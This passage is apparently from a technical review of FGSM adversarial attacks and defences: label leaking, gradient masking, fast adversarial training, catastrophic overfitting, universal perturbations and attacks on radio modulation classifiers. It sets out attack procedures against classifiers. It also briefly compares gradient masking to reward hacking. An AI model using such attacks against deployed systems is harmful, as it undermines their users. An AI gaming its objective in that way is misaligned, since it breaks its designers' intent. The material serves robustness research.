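PGD's computation grows in proportion to its number of steps, since each step requires another gradient. Its advantage also depends on access to the target network. Kurakin and colleagues computed examples on one Inception v3 network and tested them on another with different random starting weights. The second network's error rates were 52% for FGSM, 51% for the basic iterative method and 32% for the iterated least-likely-class attack, which had fooled the first network almost every time. They suggest that iterated perturbations overfit to the parameters of the network used to compute them.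 A single step may therefore be the better choice for an attacker who has only a substitute model.

### Label leaking

In the table above, the network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate on attacked images than on unmodified ones. Kurakin and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on batches in which half the images were FGSM examples, and it classified 88.7% of FGSM examples with ε = 8 correctly, compared with 76.6% of unmodified images.

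They named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The network can learn to recognise this change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unmodified images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. They advised researchers who test robustness with a single step to use the model's own prediction in place of the correct label.

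They also tested the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too, but only for 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because ordinary errors on adversarial examples far outnumbered these cases.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks attacked without the correct label, so hiding the label may not be enough to prevent it. The study found a slightly negative correlation between the gradients at original and perturbed images for some small values of ε. It suggests that a step along the original image's gradient can then lower the loss. On this account, the effect comes from the shape of the loss surface, and the network doesn't have to decode a label from the perturbation.

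### Gradient masking

A more serious weakness of networks trained on single-step examples is that they remain vulnerable to iterated attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with the single-step least-likely-class attack, and its accuracy on such examples at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under the iterated version of the attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Single-step training rewards a low loss at one point, the end of the step. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, with a low loss throughout the allowed region, or by having a loss surface that curves sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points somewhere harmless while high losses remain elsewhere in the region. The second solution is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence works by making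 the gradient uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI agent maximises its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

Their measurements on Inception v3 support this account. The loss after a single-step attack was on average 19% of the loss after an iterated attack in an ordinary network, and 7% in the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between single-step and iterated perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were larger on average in the trained network, so small gradients do not explain these drops.

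If the bad gradients occur only very close to each image, an attacker can avoid them by first moving away from the image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used half of ε for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new position. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256. Both networks misclassify 22% of unmodified images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
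|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

A second gradient step is more useful than a random step against the ordinary network but less useful against the trained one, so for the trained network the gradient at the original image is worse than a random direction. The last row shows a stronger form of the 2014 anomaly. Examples computed on another network are less effective than the network's own examples against the ordinary network, as expected, but more effective against the trained one. A defence that does worse against transferred examples than against examples computed on itself is probably masking its gradients.

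As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot influence. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. An attacker with full access to the network could still defeat it with iterated steps or a random start.

### The return of single-step training

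By the late 2010s, PGD training was the standard defence and FGSM training had a poor reputation. PGD training is slow, because an attack with N steps multiplies the number of gradient computations for the training examples by N. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that FGSM training can work after all if each perturbation starts from a random point:

1. Draw every component of the perturbation at random between −ε and ε.
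2. Take one gradient-sign step of size α from there.
3. Clip every component to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, using several techniques that speed up ordinary training, and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Training method | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
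| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues called their method as effective as PGD training. That holds against the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that figure was for a different network and a weaker test attack. The network that Wong and colleagues trained with PGD themselves scored more than four points higher than their method, though it took over five times as long to train. More surprisingly, their method is a useful defence only because of one random draw per image, without which it provides no defence at all.

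Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training on MNIST with a random first step, but reached only 18% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the older method's more restricted random start and step size.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows at 0.00% are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy under PGD typically drops suddenly to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Someone who monitors training with FGSM alone would therefore see an improvement. Stopping before the collapse helps somewhat. When Wong and colleagues did this with plain FGSM training, the network kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% on unmodified images.

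A random start does not remove the problem. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubled ε to 16/255. Training with a random start then gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

Random starts might seem to help by making the training examples more varied, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that variety is not crucial. They argue that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Take α = ε, and suppose that a component's gradient is positive wherever it starts. If it starts below zero, it ends somewhere between 0 and ε. If it starts above zero, clipping stops it at ε. Its mean square is therefore

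½ · ε²/3 + ½ · ε² = ⅔ε²,

and a perturbation with d components has a length of about 0.82·√d·ε, compared with √d·ε for plain FGSM. If α = 2ε, every component ends at its limit regardless of where it started, so the perturbation has its full length again. This is the setting that collapsed in Wong and colleagues' experiment, with a step of 16/255 at ε = 8/255. The argument also fits the failure at ε = 16/255, where even the shortened perturbation is longer than a full-length one at 8/255.

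Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, targets the curvature directly by adding a term to the training loss that favours similar gradient directions at nearby points. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) connects this to the random start, reporting that adding noise to the training images also makes neighbouring gradients more alike. Three other common ways of altering training images did not have this effect.

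### Explanations and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what starts the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign. Shortly before the collapse, the FGSM step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. This resembles the reversed gradients suspected in the 2017 study of label leaking. The 2025 study proposes penalising the network for these abnormal examples, and reports that doing so prevents the collapse with almost no extra computation.

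A second account is closer to Kurakin and colleagues' idea that the network learns to recognise the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data to make the network give a chosen answer whenever it appears. Nobody plants the pattern in single-step training, but FGSM perturbations are regular enough for the network to overfit to them as triggers. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises as accuracy under PGD vanishes. The two accounts are compatible, since a network that uses the perturbation to predict the label will also have a lower loss on the perturbed image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to weight drift that does not appear in the training loss.

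*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few components, which is when the sign step differs most from the gradient's direction. The paper's measures of concentration change sharply around the collapse, but this timing does not establish which causes the other. The paper proposes replacing the sign step with the best step under a different norm, which changes components with larger gradients more.

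*SORA* lists many other remedies. Some add more initial noise and leave out the clipping. Others start from perturbations saved earlier in training, adjust the step size for each image, or skip updates where the gradient is negligible.

The best single-step methods now reach similar accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* combined its modified step with a random start and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for the starting image and the adversarial one. This combination reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and training took 1.42 times as long as with plain FGSM. The two best single-step methods in the same comparison reached 50.10% and 49.99%. As a control, the researchers kept the random start and the penalty but used the original sign step, and one of three training runs collapsed.

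## Why does FGSM need the specific input, and can one perturbation serve many?

FGSM needs the specific input because the signs of the gradient can change from one input to the next. In a linear classifier with two classes, the signs change only with the class, but in a deep network they also depend on the input's details. Gradients at different inputs still have much in common, so an attacker can find one perturbation that works on most inputs. That perturbation has to be much larger than one made for a single input.

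### How the signs depend on the input

With the label y written as +1 or −1 and the score as s = w·x + b, the loss in binary logistic regression is ln(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), and its gradient with respect to the input is

−y·w / (1 + eʸˢ).

The denominator is always positive, so FGSM's perturbation is −ε·y·sign(w). The input affects only the gradient's length, which FGSM discards. An attacker who knows the weights therefore needs to know only the input's class. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a 99% error rate for logistic regression on 3s and 7s, which required only two perturbations, one for every 3 and its negative for every 7.

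In softmax regression, the linear classifier for several classes, the input has more influence. Let wₖ be the weights of class k and pₖ the probability that the model assigns to it. The gradient of the loss is the sum, over all wrong classes k, of

pₖ·(wₖ − w_y).

Each wrong class contributes its own direction to the gradient, in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the correct class A has weights (0, 0), class B has (1, 1) and class C has (1, −2). For an input with probabilities of 0.2 for B and 0.05 for C, the gradient is (0.25, 0.1), and FGSM raises both components. For an input with 0.05 for B and 0.2 for C, the gradient is (0.25, −0.35), and FGSM raises the first component but lowers the second. The model gives A a probability of 0.75 in both cases, but the most likely wrong class changes from B to C. If one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability, the perturbation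 depends almost entirely on that class and the correct one. Ten digits form only 90 such pairs, so in that case FGSM produces far fewer distinct perturbations than there are images.

In a ReLU network, the gradient also depends on the input because the input determines which units are active. With one hidden layer, the gradient of a score is the sum of the active units' input weights, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small network whose first three units have the input weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). At the input (0, 1), these units receive 1, −2 and 1, so the middle one is off. At (1, 0.2) they would receive 4.2, −0.4 and −0.8, so the last one is off too, and its weights drop out of the gradient. Inputs that activate the same units have the same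 gradient for every score, but in a large network, two photographs of different objects will rarely activate the same units.

### One step for two inputs

A small ReLU network shows what can go wrong when an attacker reuses a perturbation. Its score is

s = |x₁| + 0.5x₂ − 0.95,

and it returns "positive" when s is above zero. Two ReLU units produce the absolute value, one active when x₁ is positive and the other when x₁ is negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both correctly positive, each with a score of 0.05, and ε is 0.2.

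The gradient of the score is (1, 0.5) at the first input and (−1, 0.5) at the second. FGSM steps against it to lower the score:

| Perturbation | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FGSM for (1, 0): (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| FGSM for (−1, 0): (0.2, −0.2) | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Shared: (0, −0.2) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Each FGSM step fools the network on the input it was computed for and makes the other input harder to misclassify. The two inputs have the same class and score, so an attacker who knew only the class and score could not tell which step to use.

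The shared step changes only x₂, the component on which the two gradients agree. It fools the network on both inputs, but it lowers each score by only 0.1, while the input's own FGSM step lowers it by 0.3. No shared step within the limit can lower both scores by more than 0.1, because any change to x₁ raises its absolute value for one input by as much as it lowers it for the other. The inputs (1.1, 0) and (−1.1, 0) each score 0.15, so no shared step within the limit fools the network on both, although FGSM succeeds against each separately.

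An attacker can find the shared step by averaging the gradients of the loss before taking the sign. The entries for x₁ cancel, leaving those for x₂. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses an iterated form of this idea against neural networks that correct errors in received data. It averages the gradient over many sample inputs, moves the perturbation a little in that direction, returns it to the allowed region and repeats. This requires a new gradient for every sample at every step, but the attacker can do all of this work before the attack.

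### Goodfellow's claim and the later label

Goodfellow and colleagues expected perturbations to be reusable, writing that "adversarial perturbations generalize across different clean examples" because a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact starting point. They reasoned that a large enough perturbation works whenever its dot product with the gradient of the loss is positive, a condition that many directions meet.

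In the two-input network, the shared step has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss at both inputs. The FGSM step for (1, 0) has a negative dot product with the gradient at (−1, 0), where it fails. Whether a perturbation carries over to another input therefore depends on how the gradients at the two inputs are related. Goodfellow and colleagues reported no experiment on this, but they did test whether the same perturbed images fooled other models.

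Later researchers describe FGSM in nearly opposite terms. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) classes it as "per-instance generation" because the attacker has to compute a separate perturbation for each image. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a one-step, input-dependent attack. Both labels correctly describe how an attacker makes the perturbation. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) goes further and states that FGSM's perturbations can fool a network only on a single image. This is not true as a general rule, since for logistic regression FGSM gives every image of a class the same perturbation.

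*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) measured how much less often an attack on a neural network succeeds when the attacker knows only the input's class. Its baseline, which linearises the network around each input as FGSM does, succeeded on 97.47% of MNIST digits, while a version with one perturbation per class succeeded on 87.49%. On more varied images, the class-wise version's success rate fell to 51.75% on CIFAR-10 and between 34% and 51% on several ImageNet networks, but a random perturbation succeeded on only 8–10%. The class therefore supplies most of what the attacker needs on simple data, much as in logistic regression, and a substantial part of it on photographs.

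### The universal perturbation of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, dropped even the class. They looked for one perturbation v, within a fixed size limit, that changes a network's label for most natural images. Three of the four researchers had earlier developed DeepFool, which approximates the shortest perturbation that carries an image across the nearest decision boundary, and their new algorithm uses it repeatedly:

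1. Start with v = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label changes, go on to the following image.
3. If the label stays the same, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that changes it.
4. Add the extra perturbation to v, and bring v back within the size limit.
5. Go through the images again until v changes the labels of the desired share of them.

An addition that helps with one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, which is why the algorithm makes several passes.

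They used 10,000 training images, ten from each ImageNet class, and tested the resulting perturbation v on the 50,000 validation images. They limited v either to 10 brightness levels per pixel or to a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of an average image's length. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Its last column gives the range of fooling rates on the other five networks for the same perturbation, under the per-pixel limit.

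| Network used to compute v | Per-pixel limit | Length limit | On the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5–50.5% |

The perturbations fooled the networks almost equally often on the validation images and on the images used to compute v, so they generalized beyond the sample. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set.

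A fooling rate counts any change of label, including a change from a wrong label to the right one, so it differs slightly from an error rate. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, note that the difference can matter for networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which classify at most 80% of unmodified ImageNet photographs correctly. At the high rates in the table, however, most of the changed labels must be errors.

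Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested Goodfellow's claim. They computed a perturbation for one randomly chosen image, once with FGSM and once with DeepFool, scaled it to various lengths and added it to the rest of the validation set. They compared the results with those for the universal perturbation, random noise, the mean of the images and the plain sum of the perturbations for many images. At a length of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the images and random noise on 10%. The other perturbations also had much lower rates than the universal one. For this network, a single FGSM perturbation is a poor substitute for a universal one, even at equal length. The weak result for the plain sum suggests that the repeated checking and correction in the universal perturbation algorithm also matters.

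In *Fast-UAP*, Dai and Shu (2019) suggest that simple addition is inefficient because the shortest perturbations for different images can point in opposing directions and partly cancel. The two-input network has the same problem, since the x₁ entries of its FGSM steps cancel completely. For each image, Dai and Shu therefore choose an extra perturbation that changes the label and points as closely as possible in the direction of the current v, even if a shorter one exists. Across seven ImageNet networks, this increased fooling rates by 9% on average and took less time and fewer images.

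The universal perturbations tended to move images towards a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called these dominant labels and suspected that they occupy large regions of the input space. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied the effect by comparing the scores that a network computes before softmax for an image, for a perturbation and for their sum. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains features so strong that the image acts like noise beside it. If so, the perturbation hardly has to fit the image. This also let them compute targeted universal perturbations from unrelated images, without any of the network's training data.

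### Shared boundary directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that one perturbation can work on thousands of unrelated photographs because the decision boundaries near different images face in similar directions. The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary it crosses, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. They collected these perturbations for many validation images, scaled each to length 1 and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors.

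A small number of directions accounted for most of CaffeNet's vectors. This places them between the vectors of a two-class linear classifier, which would all lie along one line, and random vectors, which would need a great many directions to describe. As a check, the researchers drew a random perturbation of length 2,000 from the 100 leading directions and added it to images they had not used in the decomposition. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a perturbation drawn from all directions. The universal perturbation does far better, because the algorithm computes its direction to fool the network on as many images as possible.

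They also estimated how long a universal perturbation would have to be if the decision boundaries near different images were unrelated. In that case it would work no better than random noise, which has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes an image's classification, where d is the number of components in the image. For most of the ImageNet images, that length is about 20,000, ten times the length they needed.

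The same estimate lets us compare the universal perturbation with one made for a single image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 components, so √d is close to 390, and the shortest perturbation for one image has a length of roughly 50. The universal perturbation was about forty times as long. A shorter one may exist, because the algorithm stops at the desired fooling rate and does not search for the smallest possible v. Still, the difference is so large that an attacker who has the image should clearly use it to compute the perturbation.

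*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses these shared directions to attack a model whose gradients are unavailable. It builds a small set of directions from gradients on an auxiliary dataset and a reference model, then searches only within that set. The directions carried over well between architectures and datasets. The paper suggests that models trained on natural images learn similar low-level features, such as edges and textures, whatever their task. The attacker still searches separately for each input, but has far fewer directions to try.

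### A universal perturbation from FGSM steps

Kamath and colleagues asked whether FGSM's own perturbations share a direction. They computed FGSM steps for 64 ImageNet images, scaled each to length 1 and used singular value decomposition to extract the leading direction. That direction, scaled to the desired length, was their universal perturbation. They did the same with plain gradients and with DeepFool, and gave the same 64 images to the 2016 algorithm. These are the fooling rates for VGG-16, with lengths as a share of an average image's length:

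| Source of the perturbation | 4% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| FGSM steps | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| DeepFool steps | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| The 2016 algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |

FGSM's steps are nearly as good a starting point as the others, and they share a component that works on images outside the sample. Kamath and colleagues' claim that their results are comparable to the state of the art holds only when the attacker has very few images. With 10,000 images, the 2016 algorithm had fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of the validation set at about the same relative length as in the first column. The 10% in that column is no higher than the rate for random noise on CaffeNet, and the table has no random-noise baseline for VGG-16. The evidence that perturbations carry over to new images is stronger at the larger lengths. Using 128 or 1,024 images did not improve the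 rates, so the limit is probably the method rather than the sample size.

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) had used a similar decomposition inside the network. Its method looks for the input direction that most changes the output of a chosen hidden layer, averaged over the sample images. Kamath and colleagues report that this method achieves a fooling rate above 40% using 64 images and a perturbation of 10 brightness levels per pixel. It requires access to the hidden layers and a search for the best layer to attack.

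Kamath and colleagues also proved a relation between shared directions and fooling rates. Let u be the attack direction for a random input, scaled to length 1, and let λ be the highest average of (u·v)² that any fixed direction v can achieve. If λ is 1, all the attack directions lie along a single line. Their theorem states that a perturbation along v has a fooling rate of at least

(the original attack's fooling rate) − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²),

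if its length is 1/δ times the length of the longest original perturbation, for any δ below √λ. Suppose the original attack fools the model on 95% of inputs, λ is 0.9 and δ is 0.5. The shared perturbation then works on at least 82%, at twice the length. If λ is only 0.1, the subtracted term is at least 0.9, and the guarantee is almost worthless. The proof assumes that any perturbation which reaches far enough along an input's own attack direction also fools the model, which is plausible only close to the input.

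The theorem is also limited because squaring u·v removes its sign, so the proof covers only an attacker who can choose whether to add or subtract v for each input. In logistic regression λ is exactly 1, yet a fixed perturbation that fools the model on 3s pushes every 7 further from the boundary. The two-input network is even less favourable, because the leading direction of its two gradients is x₁, on which they disagree. A fixed step along x₁ helps the attack on one input and harms it on the other. Averaging the gradients keeps their signs and finds x₂. In a network with many classes, a push in the "wrong" direction may still move an input across another boundary, which could be why the method works as well as it does on ImageNet.

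### When training produces a shared direction

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that ordinary training can make a network vulnerable to a shared perturbation even when a robust network exists. Their inputs have d components and form k clusters, each with one of two labels. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and are trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

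The perturbation in the theorem is a multiple of

z = y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + yₖμₖ,

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ is its label, +1 or −1. Subtracting it from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones changes the network's answer for almost all new inputs. As in logistic regression, the attacker needs only the class. If both labels are common among the clusters, the required length is of the order of √(d/k). With 10,000 components and 100 clusters, this is about 10, leaving out constant factors, while the centres are about 140 apart.

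Frei and colleagues construct a network that resists such a small perturbation. It has one unit per cluster, and each unit is active only near its own cluster. Close to any input, the network responds only to changes in one cluster's direction, so an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8. But a trained network responds to all k directions at once, much like a linear classifier, so small changes along each direction add up. Whether inputs share an adversarial direction therefore depends on the network that training produces as well as on the data.

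The perturbation z does not depend on the particular network. It works on every network that training can converge to in this setting, so it transfers between inputs and between models for the same reason. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved a similar result, but only for the training examples. Both proofs require well-separated data and a single hidden layer, so they may explain the ImageNet results but do not prove them.

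### Knowing the input and knowing the model

An attacker who uses FGSM needs both an input and a model. Universality removes the need for the specific input, while transfer reduces the need for the target model. *BackWeak* (2025), a study of hidden triggers in neural networks, defines the two properties separately, with universality meaning success across inputs and transferability meaning success across architectures.

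| | Target model known | Target model unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Input known | FGSM on the target | FGSM on a substitute model |
| Input unknown | Universal perturbation computed on the target | Universal perturbation computed on a substitute |

Other papers do not separate dependence on the input from dependence on the model. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) contrasts FGSM, which targets individual images on a specific network, with universal perturbations that can potentially attack any image and any network. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the input data among the things a white-box attacker knows, along with the model's architecture and parameters. Under that definition, an attacker who has the entire model but has not yet seen the input would fit no category. Such an attacker is realistic,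 for example when the target uses a publicly available network on live signals.

In the 2016 results, fooling rates were lower when the attacker lacked the model as well as the input. The VGG-19 perturbation, which the attacker can prepare without seeing the validation images, fooled VGG-19 itself on 77.8% of them. On the other networks, where the attacker lacked both the input and the model, it fooled between 53.6% and 73.5%. GoogLeNet's perturbation had a similar rate on GoogLeNet, 78.9%, but did not exceed 46.2% on any other network. How well an attack transfers therefore depends heavily on the choice of substitute model.

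An attacker can compute a universal perturbation even without sample images, though they still need some trained network. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) does this by looking for a pattern that strongly disturbs the features in the network's layers. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, the average transfer rate was 41.31%, well below the rates of methods that use images.

Universal perturbations may also transfer better than input-specific ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports this as a repeated observation across models and datasets. One plausible reason is that a perturbation that must work on many images can't use details peculiar to one image, some of which may also be peculiar to one network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*,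 argue that earlier methods rely too heavily on a single fixed copy of the model and a fixed set of images. They vary both while computing the perturbation, so that it has to succeed on many combinations of model and data.

### What an input-specific attack costs

The most obvious drawback of FGSM is that it needs a new gradient for every input, so the computation during an attack grows with the number of inputs. The amount is easily manageable for a folder of photographs, but the 2025 study of intrusion detection, where the inputs describe network traffic, favors a universal perturbation because of this growth. A universal perturbation takes more computation to prepare, since the 2016 algorithm passes repeatedly over thousands of images, but using it afterwards requires only an addition.

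In an input-specific attack, the attacker also has to obtain the complete input, compute the perturbation and change the input before the classifier reads it. Someone who uploads a doctored photograph controls this order of events, but someone trying to disturb a camera or a radio receiver does not. A radio window of 128 microseconds, for example, may be over before the computation is finished.

Finally, each entry of the perturbation has to line up with the input component it was computed for. Take a linear score with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and ε = 0.1. FGSM's perturbation for a positive input is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score by 0.4. Shifting this perturbation one position to the right and dropping its last entry gives (0, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which raises the score by 0.3 and so favours the correct class. The shift would weaken the attack less if neighbouring weights mostly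 had the same sign.

A universal perturbation alone does not remove this last requirement. The score in the example is linear, so the same perturbation is already the best for every positive input, and the shift ruins it for all of them. An attacker who cannot control the alignment has to look for a perturbation that works on many inputs and at many positions.

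## How was FGSM applied to radio signal classifiers?

Early attacks on radio classifiers did not address the alignment problem. Researchers computed a gradient for each window of I/Q samples and added the perturbation directly to the network's input. A single gradient step is very effective under these conditions. In later simulations, the altered signal passed through noise and an imperfect receiver. The attack still worked in many cases, but it was somewhat less effective and also damaged the message.

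### The smallest step that causes an error

Sadeghi and Larsson started from the fast gradient method (FGM), the single step along the gradient itself, and found two faults with it. FGM always uses its full power allowance, even when a much smaller step would be enough. It also follows only one gradient, either away from the correct class or towards one chosen wrong class, although a different wrong class may be closer. Their Algorithm 1 addresses both faults:

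1. For each class, compute the gradient of the loss for that class at the input, and scale it to length 1.
2. Step against this gradient, towards the class, by half the maximum length.
3. If the label is still correct, look for a longer step in the upper half of the range. If it is wrong, look for a shorter one in the lower half.
4. Keep halving the range until it is narrow enough, then record its upper end.
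5. Compare the recorded lengths for all classes, and use the shortest with its direction.

This halving procedure is called bisection. Suppose the maximum length is 1 and the label changes at 0.3. The search tries 0.5 (wrong label), 0.25 (correct), 0.375 (wrong) and 0.3125 (wrong), so the answer lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. With 11 modulations, the algorithm computes 11 gradients, and each trial step requires only a forward pass.

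Any wrong label counts as a success, so a step towards QAM64 succeeds even if the classifier outputs 8PSK. The search assumes that once the label becomes wrong, it stays wrong for longer steps. If the maximum length fails for every class, the algorithm still returns a perturbation of that length, but the result is not an adversarial example.

Sadeghi and Larsson tested the algorithm on VT-CNN2 at three SNR levels, using half of RML2016.10a for training and half for testing. At all three levels, perturbations about as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB) made the network misclassify every signal. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise's power or less still reduced its accuracy significantly.

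These results depend on knowledge that an over-the-air attacker is unlikely to have. The windows in the dataset contain noise, so the gradient at each window depends on its particular noise as well as the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson list three limiting assumptions: the attacker knows the exact input, is synchronised with the transmitter and knows the model. They dropped all three assumptions only for a universal perturbation, which they computed by a different method.

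There is also some doubt about the decibel scale, because McClintick (2021), in *Securing Physical Layer Passband Signals Via Machine Learning*, reports that the SNR labels in RML2016.10a were not computed properly. If the labels are off by a constant number of decibels, any PNR calculated from them is off by the same amount. That would change the PNR at which total misclassification begins, but not the fact that it occurs.

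### Three positions for the attacker

Flowers and colleagues objected that such an attack assumes the attacker has already broken into the receiver's signal processing. In their own scenario, the adversary is a transmitter who wants to send a message to a friendly receiver while preventing an eavesdropper's classifier from recognising the modulation. They distinguish three positions from which someone can launch an attack:

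- **Direct access:** the attacker changes the numbers at the classifier's input. Nothing distorts the perturbation afterwards, and the friendly receiver never gets it.
- **Self-protect:** the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal before sending it. The two stay aligned with each other, but both pass through the channel and the eavesdropper's receiver. The friendly receiver gets the perturbation too.
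- **Cover:** a separate device transmits the perturbation, which meets the signal only at the eavesdropper. One such device could protect several small transmitters with little power to spare, but it cannot rely on being synchronised with them.

An attack with direct access shows how vulnerable a classifier is in the worst case. Such access is less realistic for radio than for images, and Adesina and colleagues list its absence among the properties that distinguish wireless attacks.

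A transmitter protecting itself can use FGSM because it has its own signal before anyone else does. Sadeghi and Larsson's smallest steps would work badly for it, because they move the input only just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. Flowers and colleagues therefore used ordinary FGSM at a range of fixed strengths.

### From ε to a power ratio

FGSM limits the change to each input component to ε, but a transmitter is limited by power. Flowers and colleagues convert one limit into the other. Let R be the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels, so a lower R means a stronger attack. Let s be the number of samples per symbol, with the signal scaled so that its average energy per symbol is 1.

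FGSM changes the in-phase component of every sample by ε or −ε, and does the same to the quadrature component. The perturbation's energy in one sample is therefore ε² + ε² = 2ε², and its energy in one symbol is 2sε². The ratio of the signal's energy to the perturbation's is

1 / (2sε²) = 10^(R/10),

which gives

ε = √(10^(−R/10) / (2s)).

With R = 10 dB and 8 samples per symbol, ε is √(0.1/16), or about 0.079. It is 0.025 at 20 dB and 0.25 at 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the signal.

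An ε of 0.079 is over ten times the 0.007 used in the panda demonstration, but the two are on different scales. A signal with energy 1 spread over 8 samples has a typical magnitude of about 0.35 per sample, while the perturbation's magnitude is √2 × 0.079, or 0.11. At 10 dB, the perturbation is therefore nearly a third as large as the signal. Flowers and colleagues also note that GoogLeNet's input had at least 196,608 numbers, while a radio window has 256, so far more small changes could add up in GoogLeNet.

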